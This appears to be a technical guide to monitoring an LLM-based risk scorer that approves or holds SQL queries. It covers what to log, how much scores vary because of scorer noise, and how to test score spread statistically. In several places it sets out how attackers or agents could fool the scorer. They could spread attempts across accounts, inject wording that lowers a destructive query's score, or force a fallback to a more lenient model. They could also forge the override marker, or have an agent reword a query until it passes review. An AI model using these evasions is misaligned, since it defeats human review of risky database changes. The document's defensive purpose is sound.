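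The monitor should measure score spread both within each account and across accounts, because an attacker can split attempts between accounts. Querycop suggests a similar pair of alerts for a different risk, queries that return too much data. Five violations an hour from one database user call for an investigation, while 20 an hour across all users suggest that the limit is set wrongly. For score spread, suppose an attacker makes twelve attempts, and eleven score about 85 while one scores 15. If all twelve come from one account, grouping by user shows the gap. If they come from four accounts with three attempts each, the account with the 15 also has two scores near 85, so the gap is still visible. If they come from twelve accounts, each account has only one score, and the gap appears only in a comparison across accounts.

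Comparing queries from all accounts together makes a few manipulated ones harder to spot among a busy application's ordinary queries. Grouping by user doesn't prevent this in the web shop example, where the attacker and every customer share one database user name. For shared accounts, ALTR, which makes data-security software, records both the database user and the identity of the person behind it when the two differ. That helps with employees who work through a shared tool, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in a public web page may have no identity to record. The client's network address or session may be the best substitute, if the application passes it on.

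### What to log

If a monitor stores enough detail with each score, operators can choose any window or scope for grouping later. Oracle's *Audit Record Fields*, a reference for the company's database auditing product, lists many of the necessary fields, including the command's text and parameters, the client's address and the program that sent the command, but a risk scorer needs several more.

| What to record | Why grouping needs it |
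|---|---|
| Time and outcome (ran, held or rejected) | Puts attempts in order and places them in a window |
| Fingerprint, with the library's name and version | Serves as the main key and shows when old keys need recalculating |
| Query as received, and the exact text sent to the model | Shows what the fingerprint left out and allows replay |
| Parameter values, and whether the model saw them | Preserves text that the statement itself doesn't contain |
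| Raw score and final score | Keeps score overrides from hiding part of the spread |
| Scoring model and version of its instructions | Separates scores from different scorers |
| Database user, person, application, address and session | Allows comparison per user, per application or across all accounts |

Full queries can contain names, email addresses and other private data that a pattern omits. PostgreSQL lets only administrators and users with a special permission read the text of other people's queries, and a gateway's log needs at least as much protection. Operators can also delete the full text sooner than the fingerprints and scores, but then they can't replay a query or recalculate its fingerprint.

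## How much scores vary when the same text is scored again

Before operators can call a spread of scores suspicious, they need to know how much of it comes from the risk scorer's own noise. The earlier examples assumed steady noise, with each score falling 4 points above or below its average. Real language models instead return the same score most of the time and occasionally return a very different one.

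### Temperature

The software usually chooses each token of a model's answer partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. The numbers that the model gives to the possible tokens are called logits, and the software turns them into probabilities with this formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the application's developers can usually set. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. The formula is undefined when T = 0, so the software picks the token with the highest logit instead.

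Suppose each score is a single token, and at temperature 1 a model has a 60% chance of rating a query 85, a 30% chance of rating it 80, and a 10% chance of rating it 20.

| Temperature | Chance of 85 | Chance of 80 | Chance of 20 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 19.1 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 9.5 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With an auto-approval threshold of 30, about one submission in ten would run without review at temperature 1, and about one in 46 at temperature 0.5.

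Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a language model rate how flattering each of 30 replies was, from −10 to 10, five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. On a scale from 0 to 100, these would be about 0.3, 3 and 5 points. Even at temperature 0.5, at least half of the replies got the same score all five times, so all the variation came from the others.

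Temperature matters more if the model writes out its reasoning before the score, because each token of the reasoning is another random choice, and a different line of argument can lead to a different score.

### Why scores can differ at temperature zero

A model that always outputs the most likely token should give the same answer to the same text every time, but on commercial services it often doesn't. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of this variation to the way servers process different customers' requests together.

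The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, for example, 1230 + 23.4 is rounded from 1253.4 to 1250. The order of additions therefore affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The order depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can change a customer's answer. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the parts of a graphics processor finish their work at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this as the main cause, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000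 times on the same processor gave exactly the same result each time.

To show the size of the effect, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

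Rounding changes the logits only slightly, so it can change the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied. But if "85" and "15" are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can move the score by 70 points. A scorer that reasons for several hundred tokens before giving a number also has more chances to diverge than one that writes only the number. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where small early differences can grow into different chains of thought. The number and type of graphics processors also affected the answers in that study.

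The model's design may also cause scores to vary. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks (the experts). In some systems, the choice of experts depends partly on which other requests are in the batch. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists this, rounding, and differences between a provider's machines as likely reasons for unstable results. It treats all three as hypotheses because the study used a commercial cloud service, where outsiders can observe changes in a model's answers but not what caused them.

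An organisation that runs its own model can avoid most of this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving language models, that builds on work by Thinking Machines Lab. Deterministic inference is slower. In a test by the lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

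If the scorer is deterministic, an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting a failed query unchanged. But scores can still vary between queries that follow the same pattern, because a new customer number changes the text. When two possible scores are nearly tied, that change may determine which one the scorer gives, just as rounding does.

### Measurements on a scale from 0 to 100

The closest measurements come from judges, which are language models that rate the quality of other models' output. None of the judges described here scored SQL or rated security risk, so these measurements suggest what kind of noise to expect from a risk scorer but don't establish its normal range.

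Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to judge how faithfully a program had converted pictures of tables into HTML. For each attempt, the judge listed up to five errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Kim had the judge score 312 attempts, eight for each of 39 tables, three times each at temperature zero.

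All three scores were the same in 214 of the 312 cases (68.6%). The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 2.58 points across all cases, and about 8 points in the 98 cases where the scores differed. The gap was about 10 points or more in 5% of all cases, and the largest was 25.

The judge's instructions may have affected the size of the gaps. They described what scores of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 meant, and a judge can jump from one of these values to the next when a text could fit either description. A move from 50 to 75 would match the largest gap, although Kim doesn't report which scores produced it. Two of Google's serving systems handled the requests, which may have added to the noise, but Kim could not confirm this. Many of the eight attempts at a table were identical, so the test covered fewer than 312 different texts.

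Smaller models gave steadier scores in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Two models running on local hardware each scored 300 short answers three times, also from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. The standard deviation per answer averaged 0.277 points for LLaMA and 0.395 for Qwen. The paper doesn't give the models' temperature, so it's unclear whether the steadiness came from the models themselves or from their settings.

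Those small averages include some large jumps. For LLaMA, 97.3% agreement means that only 8 of the 300 answers got differing scores. For the average across all 300 to be 0.277, the standard deviations of those 8 must have averaged about 10 points. With three scores per answer, that requires an average gap of at least 22 points between the highest and the lowest. The same calculation for Qwen gives 23 answers with an average gap of at least 11 points. LLaMA therefore changed its score less often than Qwen, but its changes were about twice as large.

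A steady score can also be wrong. LLaMA's scores averaged 23 points higher than those of nine human raters, and the correlation with them was only 0.275. If a risk scorer rates a query 15 on every replay, scorer noise did not cause the low score, but the query may still be dangerous.

### Measurements of changing verdicts

Other researchers gave a judge two answers to the same question and asked which was better. These tests produce a verdict instead of a number, but a gateway also turns each score into one of two outcomes, so the tests help show how often rescoring a query might change its outcome.

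Ayyagari ran each comparison ten times at temperature zero, using four judges on Google's cloud platform and two public sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
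| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times for 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Across all comparisons, two runs therefore disagreed about 5% of the time (12.5% × 40%), but hardly any individual comparison had a disagreement rate near 5%.

The judges differed mainly in how many comparisons their verdicts changed on between runs. Haiku was roughly 40 times more consistent than Sonnet 4.5 on both sets of questions, but on the few comparisons where Haiku's verdict did change, its runs disagreed about as often as Gemini's. Part of Haiku's consistency could be an artefact, because Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from returning stored replies to repeated requests. Stored replies would hide noise, so the true rates of disagreement for all four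 judges may be higher.

Another test suggests that missing context makes scores less steady. The judges rated single answers from 1 to 10, and some of the questions were follow-ups, such as requests to revise an earlier answer that the judge couldn't see. Gemini's scores for answers to follow-up questions varied about twice as much as its scores for answers to opening ones. A risk scorer similarly lacks context when it scores a database deletion without knowing what the table holds.

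In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how much a lower temperature reduces this variation. Two OpenAI models compared pairs of answers for 29 tasks, 50 times each at temperature 1 and 10 times each at temperature 0. The share of verdicts that differed from a task's most common verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one task, half of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts at temperature 0 still differed from its most common one.

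These figures overstate the scorer's own noise, because the test randomly changed which answer came first and a judge may favour one position. The comparison between temperatures is also slightly uneven, since verdicts tend to look more consistent than they are when there are few trials. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so a judge's verdicts would probably vary less when one answer is clearly better.

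The instability was concentrated in certain tasks. At temperature 1, the rate averaged 2.9% for about half of the tasks and 23.6% for the rest. The study sorted tasks into these groups by how much their verdicts varied, so the contrast doesn't prove that harder tasks cause more noise. However, verdicts tended to be steady on factual tasks and to vary more on coding, writing and reasoning tasks.

### What to expect from a query scorer

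A standard deviation alone describes this kind of noise poorly. A scorer that returns 81 and 89 equally often has about the same standard deviation, 4 points, as one that returns 85 in 99 cases out of 100 and 45 in the remaining case. But the second scorer occasionally gives the same text two scores 40 points apart, which could look like a successful manipulation, while the largest possible gap for the first is 8 points.

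Noise will probably be greatest for queries whose danger is unclear. Dropping a whole table is clearly dangerous, but the risk of deleting old sessions depends on what "old" means and whether anyone needs them. Scores also have less room to vary when their average is near either end of the scale. For scores between 0 and 100 with an average of *m*, the standard deviation cannot exceed √(*m*(100 − *m*)), which is 50 points for an average of 50 but about 22 for an average of 5. A baseline taken from queries that score near 0 or 100 would therefore make ordinary noise in mid-range scores look abnormal.

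The operators of each gateway need to measure how much their own scorer varies, because they can't rely on a figure from a published study. The rates in Ayyagari differed 40-fold between models on one platform, and the model's version and instructions also affect scores.

### Choosing queries for a baseline

Operators measure the baseline by replaying a sample of stored queries several times and recording how the scores vary. The sample should cover the whole score range, for example 40 queries in each of five bands: 0–9, 10–29, 30–69, 70–89 and 90–100. Taking each query from a different pattern prevents one busy application from filling the sample. If few patterns score near the auto-approval threshold, operators can add more queries there, because a small change in score can determine whether a query is auto-approved.

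A query's original score is a poor guide to its band. Some queries have a low score in the log only because that run scored unusually low, and they will usually score higher on replay. Operators can use the original scores to find candidates, then assign each query to a band by the median of its replays.

Each text needs at least five replays, which is also the minimum that Ayyagari recommends for judges. Five replays of 200 texts require 1,000 calls to the model. Even five replays can miss variation in a text's scores. If a text gets an unusual score 20% of the time, five replays have about a 67% chance of showing both the usual and the unusual score, and ten have about an 89% chance. Extra replays are most useful for texts close to the threshold.

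Testing more texts helps find rare jumps more than replaying each text more times, since the published results suggest that noise is concentrated in a minority of texts. If operators replay 200 randomly chosen texts five times each and see no large jumps, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of similar texts would show one in the same test. With only 20 texts, that limit would be about 14%.

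### Running the replays

A replay should use the stored text and the same system prompt, model version, temperature and output format as the original request. Operators should record the raw scores, since overrides would hide some of the noise.

Replays sent one after another may run under similar server conditions and so understate the noise. Spreading them over several days, at both busy and quiet hours, gives a better estimate of the noise in live scores. If the gateway can send requests to more than one provider or serving system, the log should include which one handled each replay.

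Cached replies can also make a scorer look more consistent than it is. Operators should bypass any cache of earlier verdicts in the gateway, such as the one in hoop.dev's analyser, and turn off the provider's reply caching where possible. As a fallback, Ayyagari suggests adding a random string to each request, but warns that this changes the text, so some of the measured variation will come from sensitivity to wording.

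Replies with no readable verdict should be counted separately. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, about 24% of a judge's replies had none, mostly because they ran past the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. If a gateway assigns a default score when it can't read a reply, those defaults would look like sudden jumps in the model's scores.

The invented results below show what operators might calculate for three deletions at a threshold of 30.

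| Query | Five raw scores | Gap | Standard deviation | Scores below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one draft order | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 |
| Delete old sessions | 25, 35, 25, 25, 40 | 15 | 7.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Delete all users | 95, 95, 90, 95, 95 | 5 | 2.2 | 0 of 5 |

The gateway would sometimes run the session query and sometimes hold it, even with no attack and the same text. Someone should read any query with a large gap between its scores before adding it to the baseline, because an injection that works only some of the time produces the same variation. If an attacker's query enters the baseline, later attacks will look more normal.

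### Storing and renewing the baseline

Operators should keep every replayed score, grouped by model version and score band, not just each band's average and standard deviation. The full set of scores (the empirical distribution) preserves the rare jumps and doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve. With 40 texts in a band, though, the 95th percentile of the gaps is only a rough estimate, because it depends on the two or three most variable texts.

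Keeping the individual scores also lets operators account for group size. Suppose each score has an independent 2% chance of falling 40 points below normal. A group of five scores has about a 10% chance of containing such a drop, and a group of 50 has about a 64% chance. A gap that is rare among five replays may therefore be common in a pattern with many scores, so operators who set alert limits from the baseline have to compare groups of equal size.

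Operators need a new baseline whenever the model, system prompt, temperature or output format changes. Ayyagari points out that a provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the version name customers see. To catch this, operators can rescore a fixed set of texts every week, perhaps 20 from across the score range, and repeat the full measurement if those scores shift.

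## Harmless reasons why similar queries get different scores

Even without an attack, the scores for one query pattern can vary much more than scorer noise would explain. The queries may differ in how dangerous they are, or the gateway may have changed how it scores them or records the result.

### Values that change the real risk

Fingerprints leave out constants, but a constant can affect a query's risk more than the rest of the statement does. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 99990` might remove the ten newest orders, while `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id > 0` removes all of them. The two queries share a fingerprint, but a scorer that rates the first 20 and the second 90 is working correctly.

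The number of rows affected distinguishes many of these cases. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command estimates how many rows a statement would involve without running it. pg_guard, a proxy for PostgreSQL, already blocks deletions and updates that would affect too many rows.

If a query pattern's scores rise and fall with the estimated row counts, the different values in the queries probably explain the spread. They don't explain why one query scores 85 and another 15 when both would delete the whole table. An attacker who wants to empty a table can't lower the row count without giving up that goal, so comparing only queries with similar row counts doesn't hide the attack. The estimates can be out of date, so grouping queries into rough bands is safer than matching exact row counts.

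Two queries can change the same number of rows but differ in risk, as when one sets an account's role to "viewer" and the other sets it to "admin". Operators can list the columns where the value affects risk, such as roles and permissions, and compare scores separately for each value.

### New versions of the model

A new version of a model can be consistently stricter or more lenient than the old one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. In all five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same developer, the average score shifted by more than chance could explain. It fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The other three shifts were 71, 45 and 19 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, the five shifts would range from about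 2 to 13 points. The shift also varied between essays, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points on the original scale, depending on the pair.

Suppose a gateway changes its model halfway through the period a monitor is comparing, and the new version scores every query in a pattern 13 points lower. The change adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 13² ≈ 42 to the variance. Scorer noise contributes another 16, as in the earlier examples, so the standard deviation rises from 4 points to about 7.6. That is far less than the 24 points in the example with two successful injections, but it could still set off a sensitive alert. A version change would usually affect many patterns at once, whereas an attacker is more likely to target one or a few.

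The model name in the gateway's settings may not identify the version. In Envoy AI Gateway's *Model Name Virtualization*, an example request for `gpt-5-nano` returns the name `gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07`, so the log should store the name in the reply. Some replies also include a system fingerprint, which is unrelated to query fingerprints. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* explains that the system fingerprint identifies the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings. It changes when the customer alters the request parameters or when OpenAI updates its infrastructure, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft also tells developers to monitor it for backend changes. A new system fingerprint doesn't prove that scores have shifted, but it is a good reason to rescore the fixed set of texts.

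In Sunkavalli's data, comparing 20 essays under both model versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Each essay's score was the average of three attempts, so a gateway would also need to score each text several times to match this. Operators can avoid unexpected upgrades by requesting a dated version, but only while the provider offers it. For example, one of the 12 models stopped accepting Sunkavalli's requests partway through the study.

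### Revised prompts

Rewording the scorer's instructions can change its verdicts even if the meaning stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each prompt to judge the same set of answers from six models to 400 potentially harmful requests. Depending on the prompt, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. Differences in surface wording alone changed the share judged harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points. The effect was absent for harassment and largest for copyright, where Zhang thinks what counts as harm is open to interpretation.

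Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found smaller effects on numerical scores. They had ten recent models rate the toxicity of sentences, using three prompts and four rating scales. Changing only the prompt's level of detail moved a judge's average rating by about 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 7, equivalent to 2.5 points out of 100. These results are compatible with Zhang's, because a small change in strictness can flip many borderline yes-or-no verdicts. Similarly, with an auto-approval threshold, a revision that moves scores by 3 points can change the outcome for queries that score within 3 points of the threshold.

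Neither study reran its judges unchanged, so some of the individual verdicts might have changed anyway. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured both effects on the same material. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark at temperature zero, and each comparison ended in a win, a loss or a tie. Rerunning the default setup unchanged altered 21.2% of the outcomes. A label-only setup, which asked for the verdict without any reasoning, gave a different outcome from the default on 41.6% of prompts. To estimate how much of this came from the new instructions, Yorke subtracted the average rate at which the two setups disagreed with themselves:

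excess = D(old, new) − ½ [D(old, old) + D(new, new)]

D is the share of outcomes that differ between two runs. It was 5.6% for two runs of the label-only setup, so the excess was 41.6 − ½ (21.2 + 5.6) = 28.2 percentage points. Most of the changed outcomes became ties. The label-only setup also dropped several other instructions, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reasoning. Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, and the rates would probably be lower for clearer cases.

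In another setup, the judge had instructions to put accuracy first. This moved the average score by only half a point out of 100, but the share of outcomes that changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than with reruns. Some outcomes moved up and others down, so comparing only average scores before and after a revision could miss the change. Operators who revise a scorer's prompt can instead replay a sample of stored queries twice under each version and apply Yorke's formula to whether each query would run or wait for review.

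### Fallback providers

A gateway may switch to another company's model when its usual one fails. Querycop's runbook suggests considering this if an outage lasts more than an hour. Other software, such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to different models, can switch for a single request. OpenRouter's guide *Model Fallbacks* says that any error can trigger a fallback by default, and that the reply includes the name of the model that answered.

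Scores for the same output can vary far more between models than between repeated runs of one model. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 score 200 outputs from 0 to 1 on each of several measures. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation averaged between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the measure. Across the three models, it averaged between 0.100 and 0.221, two to four times as much. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be about 4 or 5 points for one model and 10 to 22 points for a mixture of the three.

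Much of the disagreement came from different standards. On faithfulness to a source text, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score of the three for 90% of outputs. It marked an answer down unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. The judges also ranked the outputs differently, so adding a fixed number of points to the strict judge's scores would not make them comparable. Models agreed more closely on the simpler task in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, where changing only the model moved the average toxicity rating by at most the equivalent of 9 points out of 100. Models may not agree that closely on SQL, so a monitor should only compare scores from the same model.

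An attacker may also be able to cause a fallback. OpenRouter's list of errors that trigger one includes moderation flags and overlong inputs, as well as rate limits and downtime. If the fallback model is more lenient, an attacker could reach it by padding a query or adding text that trips a content filter. A query that went to the fallback model while the main model was answering everything else deserves a closer look.

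### Failed scoring calls

Sometimes the model times out or returns something the gateway can't read. Products handle these failures differently. Querycop lets queries continue without a score when its model is unavailable, although destructive ones still need human approval. OW-KAI Technologies' *Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a scorer for AI agents' actions that records a failure as 95 out of 100 and sends the action to a person. Xgenious, whose software checks online orders for fraud, counts an order as safe if both the main and fallback providers fail.

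Any default score recorded for a failed call can create a false gap. If a pattern normally scores 12, one failure recorded as 95 produces an 83-point gap, although no model gave that score. If the monitor's code treats a missing score as 0, the failure looks like a successful manipulation. Failure rates vary widely. Zhang had to discard 4.6% of the judge's replies as unreadable, while only 4 of Yorke's 17,000 calls produced no usable verdict. If 4.6% of calls fail independently, a pattern with 50 scores has about a 90% chance of including at least one failure.

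The gateway should therefore leave the score empty and record the failure in a separate status field. Operators should still count failures for each pattern, because injected text might disrupt the format of the model's reply.

### How the score override distorts the data

Querycop's score override can hide the drop in score that a monitor is looking for. In the log, a copy that scored 4 appears more dangerous than one that scored 15.

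The override can also exaggerate the differences between scores. Suppose four harmless deletions get raw scores of 8, 9, 11 and 12. The server records them as 50, 50, 11 and 12, so the range grows from 4 points to 39 and the standard deviation from about 2 to 22. This will happen often in any pattern of deletions whose raw scores fall on both sides of 10.

Calculating spread from raw scores avoids both problems, but Querycop's runbook doesn't list a field that holds them. The recorded `risk_score` is the value after the override. Each overridden entry has the text `[score overridden by safety check]` in its `risk_reason` field, so operators can distinguish an overridden 50 from an original score of 50. For an overridden 50, they can tell only that the raw score was below 10, and therefore more than 75 points away from an 85.

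The model writes the reason text, so a manipulated model could add a false marker. A monitor should trust the marker only if the recorded score is exactly 50 and the query contains one of the override's keywords.

### Rewording without hostile intent

People and programs also have ordinary reasons to revise a query until it passes. Suppose a gateway holds a developer's query to delete old login sessions. The developer cancels it, narrows the date range, then splits the job into small batches, and the third version runs. An AI coding agent might do the same in seconds. Some tools encourage this kind of correction. For example, pg_guard's messages are worded so that AI tools such as Claude and Cursor can learn to make better database calls.

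When a developer edits a deletion query so that each version puts less data at risk, the risk scores should fall. The estimated number of rows deleted also falls, which distinguishes these edits from an attacker's attempts to get the same deletion approved.

Other honest edits are much harder to tell from an attack. A developer tired of waiting might add a quoted string saying a manager has approved the deletion, or an agent might add a column name that describes the data as temporary. If the score drops while the query's effect stays the same, the wording has got the query past human review. The logs would look the same if an attacker had made the edit, and the data is at the same risk if the claim is wrong. To judge intent, an analyst needs information beyond the scores, such as who controls the account, whether the work was planned, and how the sender explains the changes.

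Programs may also resend a query unchanged after losing a connection. If the text sent to the model is identical, a difference in score comes from noise in the scorer or a change to it.

### Checks for each cause

| Cause | Typical trace | Field or check |
|---|---|---|
| Values that change the risk | Scores follow the number of rows | Row estimate and values in sensitive columns |
| New model version | Many patterns shift together | Model name and system fingerprint in the reply |
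| Revised prompt | Many patterns shift together | Version or hash of the system prompt |
| Fallback provider | Scores differ during errors or outages | Provider and model that answered |
| Failed scoring call | The same default value recurs, or scores are missing | Status of the scoring call |
| Score override | Scores of exactly 50 | Raw score, or the override marker |
| Innocent rewording | Scores fall over successive attempts | Changes in text and row estimate, then the sender's explanation |

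Finding one of these causes doesn't rule out an attack. The monitor should group the scores by the relevant field, such as model version, and check whether the spread disappears within each group. For example, if a pattern has scores of 84, 86 and 85 from an old model version and 72, 71 and 15 from a new one, the upgrade may explain the 72 and the 71, but someone still needs to read the query that scored 15.

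## Testing whether the spread is larger than normal

After a monitor groups a pattern's scores and excludes those from other models, other prompts and failed calls, it needs a measure of the remaining spread and a limit above which the spread counts as abnormal. The two invented series below each contain 12 scores in order of arrival. The auto-approval threshold is 30.

| Pattern | Scores in order |
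|---|---|
| Quiet | 62, 65, 60, 63, 61, 64, 62, 66, 63, 61, 64, 62 |
| Suspect | 63, 61, 64, 48, 62, 35, 60, 22, 57, 31, 12, 18 |

### Five measures of spread

For *n* scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄ and median *m*, the monitor could calculate:

- range = highest score − lowest score
- standard deviation *s* = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (*n* − 1))
- median absolute deviation (MAD) = median of |xᵢ − *m*|
- variance ratio = *s*² / σ², where σ is the baseline standard deviation
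- share below the threshold = number of scores below it / *n*

With a baseline standard deviation of 3, the two patterns give these results:

| Measure | Quiet | Suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 6 | 52 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 19.6 |
| MAD | 1.5 | 11 |
| Variance ratio | 0.35 | 42.9 |
| Share below 30 | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

All five measures separate these two patterns, but each has a weakness that other patterns would expose.

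The range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a range of 52 could come from one odd score among twelve or from a long decline like the one in the suspect pattern. The standard deviation uses every score, but one low score has little effect on it when a pattern has many scores.

Extreme values affect the median absolute deviation (MAD) much less than the standard deviation. NIST's *Measures of Scale* gives an example of 10,000 random numbers from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values. Their standard deviation is 998, but their MAD is only 1.16. This is a drawback here because a successful manipulation often produces the extreme score. If eleven copies of a query score between 84 and 86 and the twelfth scores 15, the MAD is only about 1 point.

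The MAD is more useful for judging how far the lowest score lies from the rest:

drop = (*m* − lowest score) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. The lone 15 has a drop of about 47, but the suspect pattern has a drop of only 2.5 because its many low scores also increase the MAD. A monitor that used only this formula would miss the suspect pattern, so the formula should supplement the standard deviation.

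The formula also fails when more than half of the scores are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This can easily happen with language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, one judge in the table-recognition study by Kim used only 12 different values across 3,806 scores. To avoid dividing by zero, the monitor can set a minimum for the denominator, such as the baseline standard deviation.

The variance ratio accounts for how noisy the scorer normally is. But when the baseline is very small, trivial differences produce large ratios. With a baseline standard deviation of 0.3, scores that vary by about 2 points give a ratio of 44, slightly higher than the suspect pattern's. A monitor that uses the ratio should therefore also require a minimum gap in points.

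The share below the threshold is the only measure here that reflects what happened to the queries. But it counts scores of 29 and 31 differently, while counting 31 and 95 the same. It also gives no early warning, because in the suspect pattern it stays at zero until the eighth query, which runs without review.

None of the five measures uses the order of the scores, so a monitor needs a separate test to detect a trend.

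### Why the range grows with group size

Each new score can widen a pattern's range but never narrow it. The table shows the average range for independent scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.

| Number of scores | Average range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 15.0 |

A fixed limit of 12 points on the range would rarely flag a harmless pair of scores but would flag most harmless groups of 50. NIST advises caution about using the range for large groups. A monitor that uses it needs to either set a different limit for each group size or calculate the range from a fixed number of recent scores.

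### The chi-square test

Statistics textbooks offer a test for whether a group's variance is larger than expected. OpenStax's *Test of a Single Variance*, a chapter from a free textbook, gives the formula:

χ² = (*n* − 1)*s*² / σ²

The test statistic is the variance ratio multiplied by *n* − 1. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For 12 scores, only 0.1% of harmless groups would exceed about 31. With σ = 3, the statistic is 3.8 for the quiet pattern and 472 for the suspect pattern.

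A monitor can repeat the calculation as each score arrives. The table shows this for the start of the suspect pattern, using limits from LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*.

| Scores so far | Latest score | χ² | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 48 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 62 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| 6 | 35 | 75.3 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 22 | 190.5 | 24.3 |

The result exceeds the limit at the fourth query, four queries before any query runs without review. This warning is possible only because the scores drift down before one falls below the threshold.

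The result depends on the choice of σ as much as on the scores. A σ of 3 accounts only for scorer noise, but harmless queries in some patterns also differ in risk. If this pattern's scores normally had a standard deviation of 12, the suspect result would be 29.5, just under the limit, and the same scores would count as normal.

### Why occasional jumps make the chi-square limit unreliable

The occasional large jumps in a language model's scores don't fit a bell curve. Suppose a scorer returns a text's usual score 99% of the time and a score 30 points lower the other 1%. The standard deviation of its scores is also about 3. In a group of 12 harmless scores, a single low one raises χ² to about 92, far above the limit of 31. About 11% of such groups contain at least one low score, so the false positive rate is about 11% instead of 0.1%.

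Collecting more scores makes this worse. In a group of 50, one low score still puts the group over the limit of about 85, and about 39% of groups contain one. *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test*, a paper by the makers of the statistics program Minitab, also warns that even small departures from a bell curve can make the chi-square method inaccurate, and that larger samples then make it less accurate.

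Minitab instead uses Bonett's 2006 method, which corrects for how often extreme values occur. In Minitab's simulations, it needed a sample of 20 when extreme values were no more common than in a bell curve, at least 80 when they were moderately common, and at least 200 when they were very common. Many attackers would succeed long before a pattern had 80 scores.

### Limits taken from measured scores

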